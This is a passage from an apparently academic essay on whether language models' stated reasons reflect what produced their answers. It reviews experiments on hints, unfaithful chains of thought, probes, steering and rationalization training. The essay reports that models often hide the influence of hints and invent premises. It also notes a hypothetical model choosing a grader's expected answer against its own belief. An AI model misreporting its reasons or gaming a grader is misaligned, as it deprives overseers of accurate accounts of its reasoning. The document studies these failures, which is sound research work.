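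Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked to compare the latitudes of the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river lies south of the salt flat, the model answered "no" 198 times out of 200, and in one chain of thought it explained that India is in the northern hemisphere. Asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it should have answered "yes", but it answered "no" 126 times out of 200. This time it reasoned that "south of" has no meaningful application to places on different continents. Either argument might seem plausible on its own, but the model cannot have been applying one consistent rule to both questions.

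Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to that type of comparison also had to lean towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 per cent, and the correct answer to the question it did worse on had to go against that lean. By this test, 13.49 per cent of pairs were unfaithful for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and 7.42 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The rates were much lower for the reasoning models, at 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 per cent, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

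Claude 3.7 Sonnet thus had the best result in Arcuschin and colleagues' test, although it left out most of the hints that changed its answers in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. The two results are compatible because Arcuschin and colleagues' test detects a bias only if it is strong enough to make the model contradict itself, and a model can answer consistently without mentioning an influence in the prompt.

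Arcuschin and colleagues call their finding "implicit post-hoc rationalization", but they acknowledge that they have not established the direction of causality. Models often cited different facts in answering the two questions of a pair, for example giving the same film two release dates. A tendency to answer "no" might have fixed the answer, and the model might then have written a date to suit it. Alternatively, the wording of the question might have affected which date the model recalled, and that date might have led to the answer. In that case the stated reason would be false but would still have produced the answer, like the belief of a shopper who buys a pair of stockings because she wrongly thinks it sheerer.

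They prefer the first account because the cited facts change systematically and because the models' internal states partly reveal the lean before any reasoning begins. Both findings make chance errors of memory unlikely, but they do not rule out that the lean influences which facts the model recalls. In that case, the recalled facts would still help to produce the answer.

### Motivated, resistant and aligned answers

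Mirtaheri and Belkin looked for the influence of hints inside the model as well as in its text. They tested three small open-weight models, Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B, on questions from MMLU and from sets of algebra, science and common-sense questions. For each question they wrote one prompt without a hint and one hinted prompt for every option, so that some hints pointed to the option the model would have chosen anyway.

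The hints took three forms. In one, an expert indicates the answer. In another, a tag in the prompt marks an option as correct. The third is a prefilled answer, where the conversation shows the model as having already replied "The answer is (A)", and the user then asks it to explain its reasoning and give a final answer.

Comparing the model's answers with and without the hint gives three categories. A response is *motivated* if the model chose the hinted option only when given the hint, *resistant* if it kept its original answer against the hint, and *aligned* if it chose the hinted option both times. Nearly all responses fell into one of these categories. In the few others, the model switched to an option that the hint had not suggested. "Motivated" describes only a pattern across two answers and does not imply that the model had a motive in Davidson's sense.

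The prefilled answer produced the most motivated responses, followed by the expert and then the tag. Models resisted most on algebra problems and switched most on common-sense questions, which suggests that hints work best where a model can't easily check the answer by calculation. Gemma, the smallest model, switched more than the others.

A model that defends a prefilled answer it never gave resembles a participant in a choice blindness experiment, who explains a choice that someone else swapped in. But the user had also asked for an explanation straight after the answer, so the model may have been doing what the user seemed to want. Young tested a similar hint, a claim in the prompt that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation, and it moved fewer answers than any other hint given in words. Mirtaheri and Belkin instead placed the answer in the model's own turn of the conversation.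 They also used different models, so the comparison does not show why the prefilled answer was so much more effective.

Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, to detect what the models represented internally but did not write down. For the expert and tag hints, they excluded chains of thought that contained the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata". They did not filter the responses to the prefilled answer, so some of those may mention it.

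One set of probes was used to identify which option the hint had named. At the end of the reasoning, these probes were right more than 86 per cent of the time for Qwen and Gemma in every setting. They were right less often for Llama, but still well above chance. For Qwen with an expert's hint on MMLU questions, for example, accuracy was 99 per cent at the start of the reasoning, fell close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and rose to 95 per cent near the end. The hinted option was also easy to recover when the model had not followed the hint, so finding that option in the model's internal state does not show that the hint determined the answer.

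Other probes predicted whether a response would be motivated. Before the model had written anything, they scored a randomly chosen motivated case above a randomly chosen other case 65 to 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Mirtaheri and Belkin also compared probes with a language model, GPT-5 nano, that read the entire chain of thought and judged whether the hint had swayed the answer. Probes applied before the reasoning distinguished motivated responses from aligned ones about as well as this monitor, and probes applied after it did better, though the advantage was smaller for Llama.

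The internal activity therefore contains information about the switch that a reader of the text may miss, but it is unclear what information the probes use. A model that doesn't know the answer is presumably easier to sway, so a probe might succeed partly by detecting uncertainty about the question. Mirtaheri and Belkin say it remains to be shown whether the features their probes rely on help cause the switch. The work of Cox and colleagues on pre-committed answers more directly addresses the separate question of whether the answer is already fixed at that early stage.

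### Three explanations of one switched answer

A switched answer leaves much undecided, as an invented example shows. A model is asked which of copper, aluminium, iron and lead conducts electricity best. Without a hint, it correctly chooses copper. When told that a professor thinks the answer is aluminium, it chooses aluminium and writes that overhead power lines are made of aluminium, which must therefore be an excellent conductor. It doesn't mention the professor. The example assumes that repeated trials rule out a chance switch and, again, that the model has wants and beliefs, including a want to answer correctly.

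One possibility is that the model acted on the reason it gave. The professor's opinion may have led it to consider aluminium seriously, and it may then have remembered the power lines and found them convincing. Its belief about power lines, together with its desire to answer correctly, would then be its primary reason and would have caused the answer, so the explanation would meet both C1 and C2. The hint would be an earlier cause, like a friend's remark that sets someone thinking. This account fits the fact that the model would have said "copper" without the hint, because it would not then have thought of the power lines, or would have given them less weight.

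Another possibility is that the model chose aluminium because it took the professor to know more than it did and thought deferring was the best way to be right. This would also be a primary reason, and a respectable one, since people rightly rely on experts. If the power lines played no part in the choice, the written explanation is a post hoc rationalization that replaces a good reason with a worse one.

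Finally, the model may have copied the word from the hint. Language models continue text, so the word "aluminium" next to "the answer is" may have made the same word more likely as a reply, no matter who the sentence attributed it to. In that case the hint is a mere cause, like B's place at the top of the unordered list, and the explanation did not omit an operative reason, because there was none. The remark about power lines is still a post hoc rationalization, but it gives a reason where there was none to replace.

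More than one of these explanations can be true at once. For example, the model might partly trust the professor and also find the power lines reassuring. The paired design shows that the hint made a difference, which all of these explanations predict. It therefore can't distinguish deference from copying, and it doesn't show that the stated reason had no effect.

The usual scoring can also count a false explanation as faithful. Suppose the model had copied the answer and then written "I choose aluminium because the professor is an expert." The hint test would count this as faithful because the model names the influence and says that its answer depended on it. But the explanation would misstate the model's reason, since the professor's expertise had nothing to do with the answer.

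A better test of deference would keep the hint's wording almost constant and change only how trustworthy its source is. If the model follows a professor of metallurgy but not a professor who, according to the prompt, is always wrong about metals, it is responding to the expert's reliability, which is what makes an expert's opinion a reason to choose an answer. If it follows both equally, it is more likely to be copying the hinted answer. Comparisons between the existing kinds of hint are much less informative, because the hints differ in wording and position as well as in trustworthiness. In Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiment, a tag marking the correct choice moved models less than an expert's opinion did, though a genuine answer key would be better evidence. The models may have treated the tag as less reliable or made less use of information in that format.

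Some unstated reasons would also be disreputable. Young's hint about the automatic grader gives a model that wants a high score a reason to choose the expected option even if it believes the option is wrong. That would be a fitting reason in Davidson's thin sense, and somebody monitoring the model would especially want to know about it.

### How written reasons can carry a hint's effect

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tested whether reasoning that omits a hint can still influence the answer. They first reproduced the familiar result with three small models and three question sets, where at least 80 per cent of the switched answers had a chain of thought that did not mention the hint. They then separated two ways the hint could have raised the probability of the hinted option.

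Let *p*(question, reasoning) be the probability that the model gives to the hinted option when it receives a particular version of the question followed by a particular chain of thought. Averaged over many questions,

direct effect = *p*(hinted question, original reasoning) − *p*(original question, original reasoning)

indirect effect = *p*(original question, hinted reasoning) − *p*(original question, original reasoning).

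The "hinted reasoning" is the text the model wrote after seeing the hint, without mentioning it. To measure the direct effect in the metals example, one keeps the professor's opinion in the prompt but makes the model continue from the reasoning that favoured copper. To measure the indirect effect, one removes the professor's opinion and gives the model the paragraph about power lines.

When the hint was a professor's opinion, its indirect effect through the written reasons was reliably above zero for all three models on all three question sets. For Llama-3-8B, the indirect effect exceeded the direct effect on two of the sets. When the hint was an answer in tags, the direct effect was generally larger. So the written reasons often carry part of the hint's influence, and the lack of a mention does not show that the reasons had no effect on the answer.

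In the metals example, such a result would count against the claim that the model ignored its own paragraph, but it would not show that the fact about power lines persuaded the model. A chain of thought often states the answer as well as arguing for it, and pasting "so the answer is aluminium" into a prompt might make aluminium more probable even without the argument.

Another of their tests, taken from Martin Tutek and colleagues, gets closer to individual reasons. It alters a model's parameters to make it unlearn one step of its written reasoning, then checks whether its answer changes when it answers without writing any reasoning. In Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains of thought that the test could assess contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer, although none of them mentioned the hint. The effect can at least be tied to a step stated in the reasoning. But the test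 works only where the model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning, and results differed a good deal between models.

Zaman and Srivastava also argue that many omissions reflect incompleteness, because a short text can't list everything that influenced an answer. They sampled up to 128 responses per question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* switched responses would mention the hint. For Gemma and the professor's opinion, this rose to about 90 per cent at *k* = 16. This is weaker support than it looks, because the chance of at least one mention can only rise with more attempts. A model that mentioned the hint in just 13 per cent of its responses would reach about 90 per cent in sixteen, yet most people who asked it once would not see the hint mentioned. The more informative finding is that extra attempts hardly raised this chance when the hint was a tag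 or a pattern of black squares, which suggests that the small models rarely mention those influences at all.

Only 36 per cent of the chains of thought that their automatic judge marked as mentioning the hint did so, and the judge identified only 31 per cent of all the chains that did. When they repeated their tests of whether the reasoning mattered, using only chains of thought that contained none of the hint's words, their findings held.

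### When an explanation omits a cause

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, September 2026) argues that a hint can shape an explanation that does not mention it. Suppose a clerk chose B to help his cousin. He will not mention the cousin if he is hiding the favour or if he has forgotten it, but the cousin shapes his explanation only if he is hiding the favour. A reader cannot distinguish the two cases from a transcript.

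Eftekharizadeh studied the explanations that models give for their choices after they have answered. The hint was a sentence saying that a domain expert had concluded that a particular wrong option was right. Across 2,116 questions, three small models chose that option about 22 per cent of the time without the hint, and the hint raised that rate by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked why they had chosen it, the models mentioned the expert in 0.4, 1.8 and 6.4 per cent of their explanations.

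Finding the hint inside the model while it explains itself is not conclusive either, because the hint is still in the text the model is processing. Eftekharizadeh therefore calls for a control that matches the intervention as closely as possible except for the identity of the hint. In one experiment, he copied internal activity from when the model was answering into the model while it was explaining, which shifted its prediction of the explanation's next word. On his scale, the shift was 0.194 when the activity came from a prompt with the original hint and 0.189 when the hint had named a different option. Inserting activity from elsewhere disturbs the explanation, but which option the hint named made almost no difference.

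The control was also decisive in Llama-3.2-3B, the model with the largest effect. Eftekharizadeh found a direction in its internal activity that revealed the hinted option very accurately. Erasing that direction changed the start of the explanation slightly, but more than erasing a similar random direction did. When he scrambled the labels recording which option each hint had named and repeated the procedure, the resulting direction reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect, above the limit he had set beforehand, which required a control to account for less than half.

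A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed one of the tests, but in that test the edit based on the hint was about three times as large as the edit in one control and twelve times as large as in the other. Eftekharizadeh concludes that these experiments have not established that the explanations draw on the hint. He does not conclude that they don't, because the models may use the hint in a way that his interventions missed. He tested small models and explanations given after the answer, so his numbers don't carry over to the chains of thought in the other experiments. The argument about silence still applies to them, since a chain of thought that omits a hint may also have drawn on it.

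This affects how far one can criticize the model that chose aluminium. Saying that it covered up the professor's influence implies that something about the professor shaped the explanation, while saying that it made up a reason implies that the explanation came from what the model knew about aluminium and the answer it had to defend. The hint test doesn't show which description is more accurate.

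### Identifying an internal state

Researchers might hope to settle such questions by translating a model's internal activity into words. In 2026, Kit Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic developed a method for this called the natural language autoencoder. One copy of the model turns a pattern of internal activity into a short English description, and another copy tries to reconstruct the pattern from that description. Training rewards descriptions that let the second copy reconstruct the pattern closely.

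In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld argued in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can pass this test and still be wrong about what the activity does. In their hypothetical example, a state is described as occurring with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part of the description may be enough to identify the state. If so, deleting the second part, which offers the explanation, would not lower the score. Replacing it with a false explanation would change the score only as far as the new words shifted the reconstruction.

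The same gap exists when a model switches its answer. A description such as "the professor's opinion that it is aluminium, to which the model is deferring" might allow an accurate reconstruction because it mentions the professor and aluminium, but that would not confirm that the model is deferring. Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes have a similar limit, since they recovered the hinted option even from models that had rejected it.

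Šekrst and Geld contrast reconstruction with intervention. Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found internal activity that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with the counterpart for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the activity helped produce the answer rather than merely accompanying it.

A defender of autoencoders could reply that their developers already check descriptions this way. In one case, the description of a model's activity as it began a rhyming line suggested that it planned to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted the difference between the two descriptions into a change in the model's activity, and got a line ending in "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept this evidence. They object that the reconstruction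 score does not provide such evidence, and that readers may mistake a fluent description for it. They propose reporting the part of a description that identifies a state separately from the part about what the state does, and marking the second part as a hypothesis until an intervention has tested it.

Even a successful intervention would only partly answer the question about aluminium. In another of the developers' tests, changing a description from "even numbers are rewarded" to "penalized" changed what the model chose. Šekrst and Geld point out that the state behind this might be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition to produce a certain output, because all three would respond to the change in the same way. Similarly, if removing the activity about the professor made the model answer "copper" again, that would be strong evidence that the activity helped to cause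 the answer, but the same result would be expected from either deference or copying. To tell them apart, researchers would have to test whether the activity's effect depends on how reliable the model takes the professor to be.

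## Answers settled before the reasons are written

A model can misreport its reasons even without a planted hint, if it settles on an answer and only then writes an argument for it. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this post-hoc reasoning and define it as a chain of thought whose steps the model constructs afterwards "to rationalize a predetermined answer" and which does not reflect how it decided.

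Their definition combines two claims, that the answer came before the reasons and that the reasons misreport what produced the answer. The first can be true when the second is false. For example, Cox and colleagues asked their models whether a sentence about a man speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima contains an anachronism. Suppose a model settles on "yes" as soon as it has read the sentence, because there were no iPhones in 1945, and then writes that as its reason. The model wrote its reason after settling on the answer, but the reason correctly reports what produced the answer.

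Shen and colleagues concede that nobody can observe a model's internal reasoning directly, so they relied on signs in the text. Two experts read more than 1,000 chains of thought by four models, looking for signs such as skipped steps, selective explanation and analysis that comes after the answer. They judged over 300 chains unfaithful and attributed 41.66 per cent of these to post-hoc reasoning. Most of the others were "spurious" chains, whose steps look coherent but have no real causal connection to the question or the answer. The experts agreed closely after discussing doubtful cases and discarding those they could not resolve, but this shows only that they interpreted the signs alike. A model that detected the anachronism at once might well skip steps in explaining it, and a thorough made-up argument might leave no sign at all.

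### Predicting the answer before the reasoning begins

Cox and colleagues looked for a model's answer in its internal activity before it had written anything. They tested five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. The four yes-or-no tasks were to spot anachronisms and to judge whether a conclusion follows from a few statements about the order of some objects, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the model's activity at that final colon.

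The activity at any point is a long list of numbers. For 500 training questions per task, Cox and colleagues averaged the lists that preceded a "yes" and the lists that preceded a "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

*w* = (average activity before "yes") − (average activity before "no").

The result, *w*, is a direction in the space of possible activity. They predicted the answer to a new question by measuring how closely the activity at the colon pointed in that direction. This probe's score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for always ranking a future "yes" above a future "no". They shuffled which answer was option A and which was option B, so the probe could not succeed by predicting a letter.

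The table gives the range of results across the five models, including those from two further tests in which the researchers removed the written reasoning or replaced it with a wrong argument.

| Task | Probe score | Answers changed without the reasoning (%) | Answers changed by a wrong argument (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14 | 52–78 |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2 | 10–38 |
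| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52 | 16–54 |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20 | 18–40 |

The probes did worst on logical deduction, where written reasoning helped the models most. Gemma 2 9B, for example, got 65.4 per cent of these questions right without written reasoning and 89.6 per cent with it. One would expect this if the models worked out the logic while writing but recognized an anachronism when they read it.

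A high score shows that the answer can be predicted from the activity at the colon, but not that the model has already drawn a conclusion, because anything in the model that registers a clash between "iPhone" and "Iwo Jima" will predict a "yes". When Cox and colleagues translated the probe directions into the words each one promotes, they found general concepts such as "impossible" for the anachronism task, although many of the words for the smallest Gemma model look random. They conclude that the probes detect ideas like implausibility, which settle the answer in context, rather than a state equivalent to "my answer is A". If they are right, what settles the answer may be close to the consideration that the model then writes down.

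### Removing the reasoning or replacing it

For each model and task, Cox and colleagues took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, replaced its reasoning with three dots and had it answer again. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20 per cent of the answers changed. Both exceptions were on the sports task, where Gemma 2 9B changed 52 per cent of its answers and the smallest Qwen model 32 per cent.

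This shows only that the models can answer without the reasoning, though Cox and colleagues take it as direct evidence that the models form their answers before the reasoning. In Capraru's example, someone goes to the supermarket for avocados but might have gone for yogurt anyway. Likewise, a written argument could produce an answer that the model would have reached by another route. The test also leaves unclear when the answer forms. On logical deduction, two of the Qwen models never changed an answer when they had to answer without their reasoning, yet the probes predicted those answers poorly, with scores of about 0.7. Either the answer was already there in a form that a simple probe misses, or the model worked it out at the moment of answering.

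In the replacement test, however, GPT-5 made small edits to each model's own reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. On anachronisms, where the models least needed written reasoning, they gave up a correct answer more than half the time. So argument can still change an answer that is almost perfectly predictable in advance, and "predetermined" is too strong a word for it. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as formed early but held "defeasibly", meaning that they remain open to revision.

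A model may be right to ignore a bad argument it has written. Cox and colleagues point out that if the model was confident at the start and makes a mistake while writing, it may do better to return to its first answer than to follow the mistake to its conclusion. The answer will then be right, although the text above it supports the wrong one.

### Pushing a model towards the other answer

To find out whether the direction *w* affects the answer or merely predicts it, Cox and colleagues added it to the model's activity while the model was writing. If *x* is the activity at one layer of the network, the altered activity is

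*x*′ = *x* + *αw*.

The number *α* sets the strength of the push, with positive values pushing towards "yes" and negative values towards "no". The researchers applied the push at every word after the prompt, to questions that the model had answered correctly, so every changed answer was an error. For comparison, they also pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to *w*, because a strong enough push in any direction disrupts a model, and a model that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions will change half its answers. Pushing along *w* changed more answers than pushing in random directions, especially in the larger models, which random pushes affected less.

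One of the sports questions was about the footballer Lionel Messi. Without interference, the model stated a true premise and correctly answered that the sentence was implausible. With a push of *α* = 8 towards "yes", it wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and concluded that the sentence was plausible. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, meaning that the text contains a false premise from which the wrong answer follows.

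Other pushed models gave true premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. Gemma 2 2B was told that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall and asked whether it was plausible that limes were the cheapest. It repeated that they were, then answered "no". Cox and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5-mini, sort a sample of 200 errors. It found 47 confabulations, 40 cases where the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow, and 108 where the premises were false and the conclusion did not follow either. When it sorted the same sample again, it gave the same label about four times in five. The Messi case therefore illustrates a real pattern, but not the most common one.

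### Reasoning models and actions

Models trained to reason at length might decide on their answers later. When Cox and colleagues repeated their tests on one such model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, the probes did much worse on every task except anachronisms, and pushing along *w* changed hardly any more answers than the random pushes did.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, got a different result with the reasoning models Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They studied the choice of whether to call an available software tool. Before either model began its reasoning, a probe predicted the choice with a score above 0.9 on both sets of test cases. The prediction became less accurate early in the reasoning and recovered by the end. The early prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning more than 80 per cent of the time, so the models may sometimes have changed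 their choice while reasoning.

Their strongest steering reversed between 11 and 79 per cent of the choices, depending on the model, the test and the direction, while steering along an unrelated direction reversed none. They left out GPT-OSS 20B because its architecture needs a different steering technique, which may explain why steering had little effect on it when Cox and colleagues tried.

In one test a user wrote "play baby Shark" and the only tool available set the volume. Qwen3-4B correctly replied that it could not play the song. When pushed towards using a tool, it again recognized that the tool did not match the request, but concluded that setting the volume was the right action and set it to 100. In another test, when pushed away from using a tool, it declined to search for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, although it had the right tool, because it had reasoned that it also needed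 the name of the state. But many choices stayed the same despite the push, sometimes after much longer reasoning.

How early a model settles on an answer also depends on the difficulty of the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy questions that mostly test recall, they could use probes to read the final answer from the model's internal activity far sooner than a monitor could predict it from the text. On difficult science questions that take several steps, they found genuine reasoning instead. They also found that the text backtracks or announces a sudden insight almost only in responses where the probes show a large shift in what the model believes. Such passages are therefore mostly not for show, even in models that often keep writing after they have become confident.

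### Whether an invented premise can be the reason

In the Messi case, a push towards "yes" produced the false premise that Messi plays basketball, which supports "yes". If the model has beliefs at all, was its belief in that premise its reason for the answer?

The premise is a post hoc rationalization if steering produced the answer directly and the model would have answered "yes" whatever it had written before. The limes example shows that steering can work this way, since the answer changed while the premises stayed true. Cox and colleagues use such cases to argue that steering does not work by changing the content of the reasoning, but the cases show only that it doesn't have to. In the Messi case the content did change, and the new content may have helped to produce the answer. Cox and colleagues admit that their experiment cannot settle whether it did, because they kept steering the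 model while it wrote its final answer. They suggest stopping just before that point.

If the premise did lead to the answer in the Messi case, Davidson's conditions C1 and C2 both hold, since he lets false beliefs rationalize acts. The step from premise to answer may be good, but the model arrived at the premise on the way to an answer that the push had already favoured. Similarly, a man who wants another drink may persuade himself that he has had only one, and pour a second because he believes it. He acts on that belief, but he holds it only because it lets him drink. The climber's case has a different fault, because his want and belief are genuine but make him let go only by unnerving him.

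Such a reason explains little on its own. If the model believed that Messi plays basketball, we would expect it, under the same push, to reject a sentence in which he takes a corner kick, because basketball has no corner kicks. If it instead accepts that sentence and calls him a footballer, it is changing his sport to suit the answer, and a Davidsonian interpreter would hesitate to credit it with any belief about which sport he plays.

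The models that gave way to a wrong argument make a useful comparison. Suppose GPT-5 had added the same sentence about Messi to a model's reasoning, and the model had then answered "yes" without any push. The added premise would have changed an answer that would otherwise have been "no", so it is a better candidate for the operative reason than the premise the pushed model invented, even though the model did not write it. The models might still have been continuing the text consistently without believing it, as a model can copy an answer from a hint. But they did not follow every argument, and on social acceptability they kept their own answer in at least 62 per cent of cases.

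The experiments on tool use give some evidence that invented reasons affect what a model does. On one set of test cases, the strongest push towards using a tool succeeded 62 per cent of the time when Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering and 29 per cent when it did not. One would expect this if the written reasons contributed to the effect. But Esakkiraja and colleagues pushed at every word, so the model received more pushing when it wrote more. A cleaner test would give the invented reasoning to the same model without a push and see what it does.

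Language models could also produce a closer analogue of the climber. Suppose a model writes "There is no free throw in football" and then answers "No, the sentence is implausible", but only because the word "no" in the premise made another "no" more likely. The premise is true, fits the answer and causes it, but its meaning plays no part in causing it. Unlike the effect of the climber's nerves, this is easy to test, because one can reword the premise as "Free throws belong to basketball" and see whether the answer stays the same.

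### Reasons written for a known answer

Researchers sometimes have a model write reasons for an answer it already has. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) did so in *STaR* to teach a model to reason. They gave GPT-J a few worked examples and had it write a rationale and an answer for each question in a large set. They kept the rationales that led to the right answer, trained the model on them and repeated the process. Progress stalled because the model learned nothing from the questions it kept getting wrong.

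*STaR: Bootstrapping Reasoning With Reasoning* introduced a step called "rationalization" for questions that the model had failed. The researchers marked the correct option in the prompt and asked the model for a rationale that led to it. They then removed the mark from the training data, as if the model had found the rationale without help. In one example prompt, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and "grocery cart" is marked as correct. The sample rationale in that prompt is that the answer should be the place where grocery items go before checkout, and that a grocery cart makes the most sense.

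Rationalization raised GPT-J's accuracy on common-sense questions from 68.8 to 72.5 per cent, close to the 73.0 per cent of a model thirty times larger that was trained to answer directly. On school mathematics problems, it raised accuracy only from 10.1 to 10.7 per cent, but it supplied just 0.5 per cent of the training data for that task.

Models have since used the same approach on a larger scale, which Peng and colleagues call reverse chain-of-thought generation. They measure in three ways how much the reasoning depends on the answer. The simplest counts how many of the answer's distinctive words appear in the reasoning. Another compares how uncertain the model is about each next word with and without sight of the answer:

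dependence = average of [*H*(next word | question, text so far) − *H*(next word | question, answer, text so far)].

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the model gives all the probability to one next word. If seeing the answer makes the model's next words much more predictable, the answer is guiding the text even where the text does not mention it. The third measure is the fraction by which reading the reasoning reduces the model's surprise at the answer. That fraction cannot be zero for good reasoning, since a sound argument also makes its conclusion easier to predict.

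The table gives average scores under four sets of instructions. Reasoning written without seeing the answer scores near the low end of the scale, and the answer itself, pasted in as if it were reasoning, scores near the high end.

| Instruction to the model | Words shared with the answer | Guidance from the answer, word by word | Answer predictable from the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write reasoning that leads to the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
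| Do not reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| The same, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an abstract outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer removed a few telltale words but made the text depend more on the answer at each step. Peng and colleagues suggest that the mechanism may be like that of people who try not to think of a white bear and so keep thinking of it. Whatever the cause, the increase matters because a reader who judged the reasoning by its wording would think it had improved. The outline worked better. The model lists steps such as planning, inference and checking, and describes each without giving results, for example "calculate the ratio" and not "calculate 0.5".

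Reasoning with less of this dependence also made better training material. Qwen3-8B scored 50.8 on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, after training on plain reverse reasoning, and 56.3 after training on reasoning with an outline. It scored 59.5 when the material came from a model specially trained to write such outlines.

Qwen3-8B's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, fell from 70.0 to 33.3 after training on plain reverse reasoning. After training with outlines it scored 40.0, or 44.2 with the specially trained writer. Peng and colleagues read the fall as a sign that a model trained on reasoning written backwards learns a direct and confident style that fails when it doesn't know the answer in advance. They also say that the training questions, which came from a public chatbot site, contained little comparable mathematics, so some of the fall is probably due to the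 subject matter. Their comparison with ordinary forward reasoning suggests a smaller effect. On ArenaHard, training on reasoning that a strong model wrote without seeing the answer led to a score of 45.2, against 44.0 for plain reverse reasoning.

### From justification to reason

Cushman argued that a person's made-up reason for one act can become the real reason for the next. The same could happen to a model trained on justifications written to fit answers already given. When it is later given a question with no answer marked, it writes a rationale before answering, and the answer may depend on that rationale.

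The best evidence comes from arithmetic. Zelikman and colleagues gave GPT-J two numbers and their total and asked it to write out the column addition. After one round of training on its own worked sums, including those written with the answer in view, its accuracy on two-digit addition rose from under 1 per cent to 32 per cent. After further rounds it also solved many sums with more digits than any it had trained on. Mistakes in the working almost always led to wrong answers, so the model was finding new totals with the kind of steps it had first written to reach known ones.

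On common-sense questions this is harder to establish. A model guessing among five options is right a fifth of the time, and the method keeps any rationale that ends in the right answer. Zelikman and colleagues found rationales that merely asserted that the answer had the property the question asked for. They also found that people preferred the trained model's rationales to those it wrote before training, but that preference is evidence only of how the rationales read and doesn't show what produced the answers.

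The grocery cart example contains both kinds of material. "Groceries go there before checkout" rules out the other options, including "mouth" and "fruit basket", and a model that learned to look for such facts could use them on new questions. "Makes the most sense" fits any option equally well. A model that learned only to write that phrase would have learned a way to justify answers, and its later rationales would be post hoc like the one it learned from. To tell which a model has learned, one can change the fact in its rationale and check whether the answer changes too, as Cox and colleagues did when they gave their models wrong arguments.

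## Inferences that fail when the two meanings are merged

Experiments on hints and on early answers support fairly narrow claims. Readers can easily draw wider ones from them by equivocating on "rationalize", using it in one sense in a premise and in the other in the conclusion. The six inferences below all make this mistake or come close to it, and the purchasing assistant that chose supplier B provides a counterexample to each. As before, most of the counterexamples assume that the assistant has wants and beliefs.

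### "It gave the reason afterwards, so it made the reason up"

The premise is that the assistant's explanation was "post hoc", meaning that the assistant stated its reason after the choice. It does not follow that the explanation was a "post hoc rationalization" in the everyday sense, which implies that the stated reason did not produce the choice. In the delivery case, the assistant explained itself only when the buyer asked, and the explanation was true.

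*Recon* (2026), a paper on modelling individual users' behaviour, comes close to building this inference into a definition. It defines reasoning as the hidden process that prompted the user's action, and rationalization as a "post-hoc explanation obtained conditioned on the action", meaning one written by someone who already knows what the user did. The paper correctly says only that such an explanation *may* fail to reflect the process, since the definition also covers explanations that do reflect it. When the buyer asks "why B?", the assistant's choice is already part of the conversation, so any reply is conditioned on that choice, including an accurate one. A reader who remembers the definition but forgets the "may" will treat every such reply as an invention.

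D'Oro argues that a reason has the same form before and after the act. Someone deciding whether to go to Dublin and someone explaining later why she went can use the same argument: there is a conference on metaphilosophy there, she wants to hear the papers, so she goes. So we can't tell from the form of the argument whether someone has substituted a nobler reason afterwards.

The fact that an explanation came after the choice is weak evidence that it was invented. True explanations usually come afterwards too, and if they are as likely to do so as invented ones, the timing does not change the odds that an explanation is true. The timing does show that the words of the explanation did not produce the choice, which matters to anyone who hoped to read them as the assistant's deliberation. It also matters who wrote the explanation, because a second program that never saw the delivery times could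 only guess the reason from the choice itself.

### "The reason makes sense of the answer, so it was the model's reason"

Here "rationalize" has Davidson's thin sense in the premise, where a reason only has to make sense of the choice, and the full sense in the conclusion, where the reason must also have led to the choice. In the praise case, fast delivery makes sense of choosing B but did not lead the assistant to choose it.

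*Recon* shows how easily several reasons can fit one act. If someone orders orange juice, "I was feeling thirsty" and "I like orange juice" both make sense of the order. The paper prefers the second because it also rules out ordering water. A reason that singles out what the agent did is better because it is less likely to fit by accident. If B is the only supplier that can deliver within four days, "the line runs out of parts in four days" fits only B, whereas "we needed parts" fits any supplier. But such a reason may still not be the one the agent acted on, since someone who likes orange juice may order it because it is the cheapest drink on the menu.

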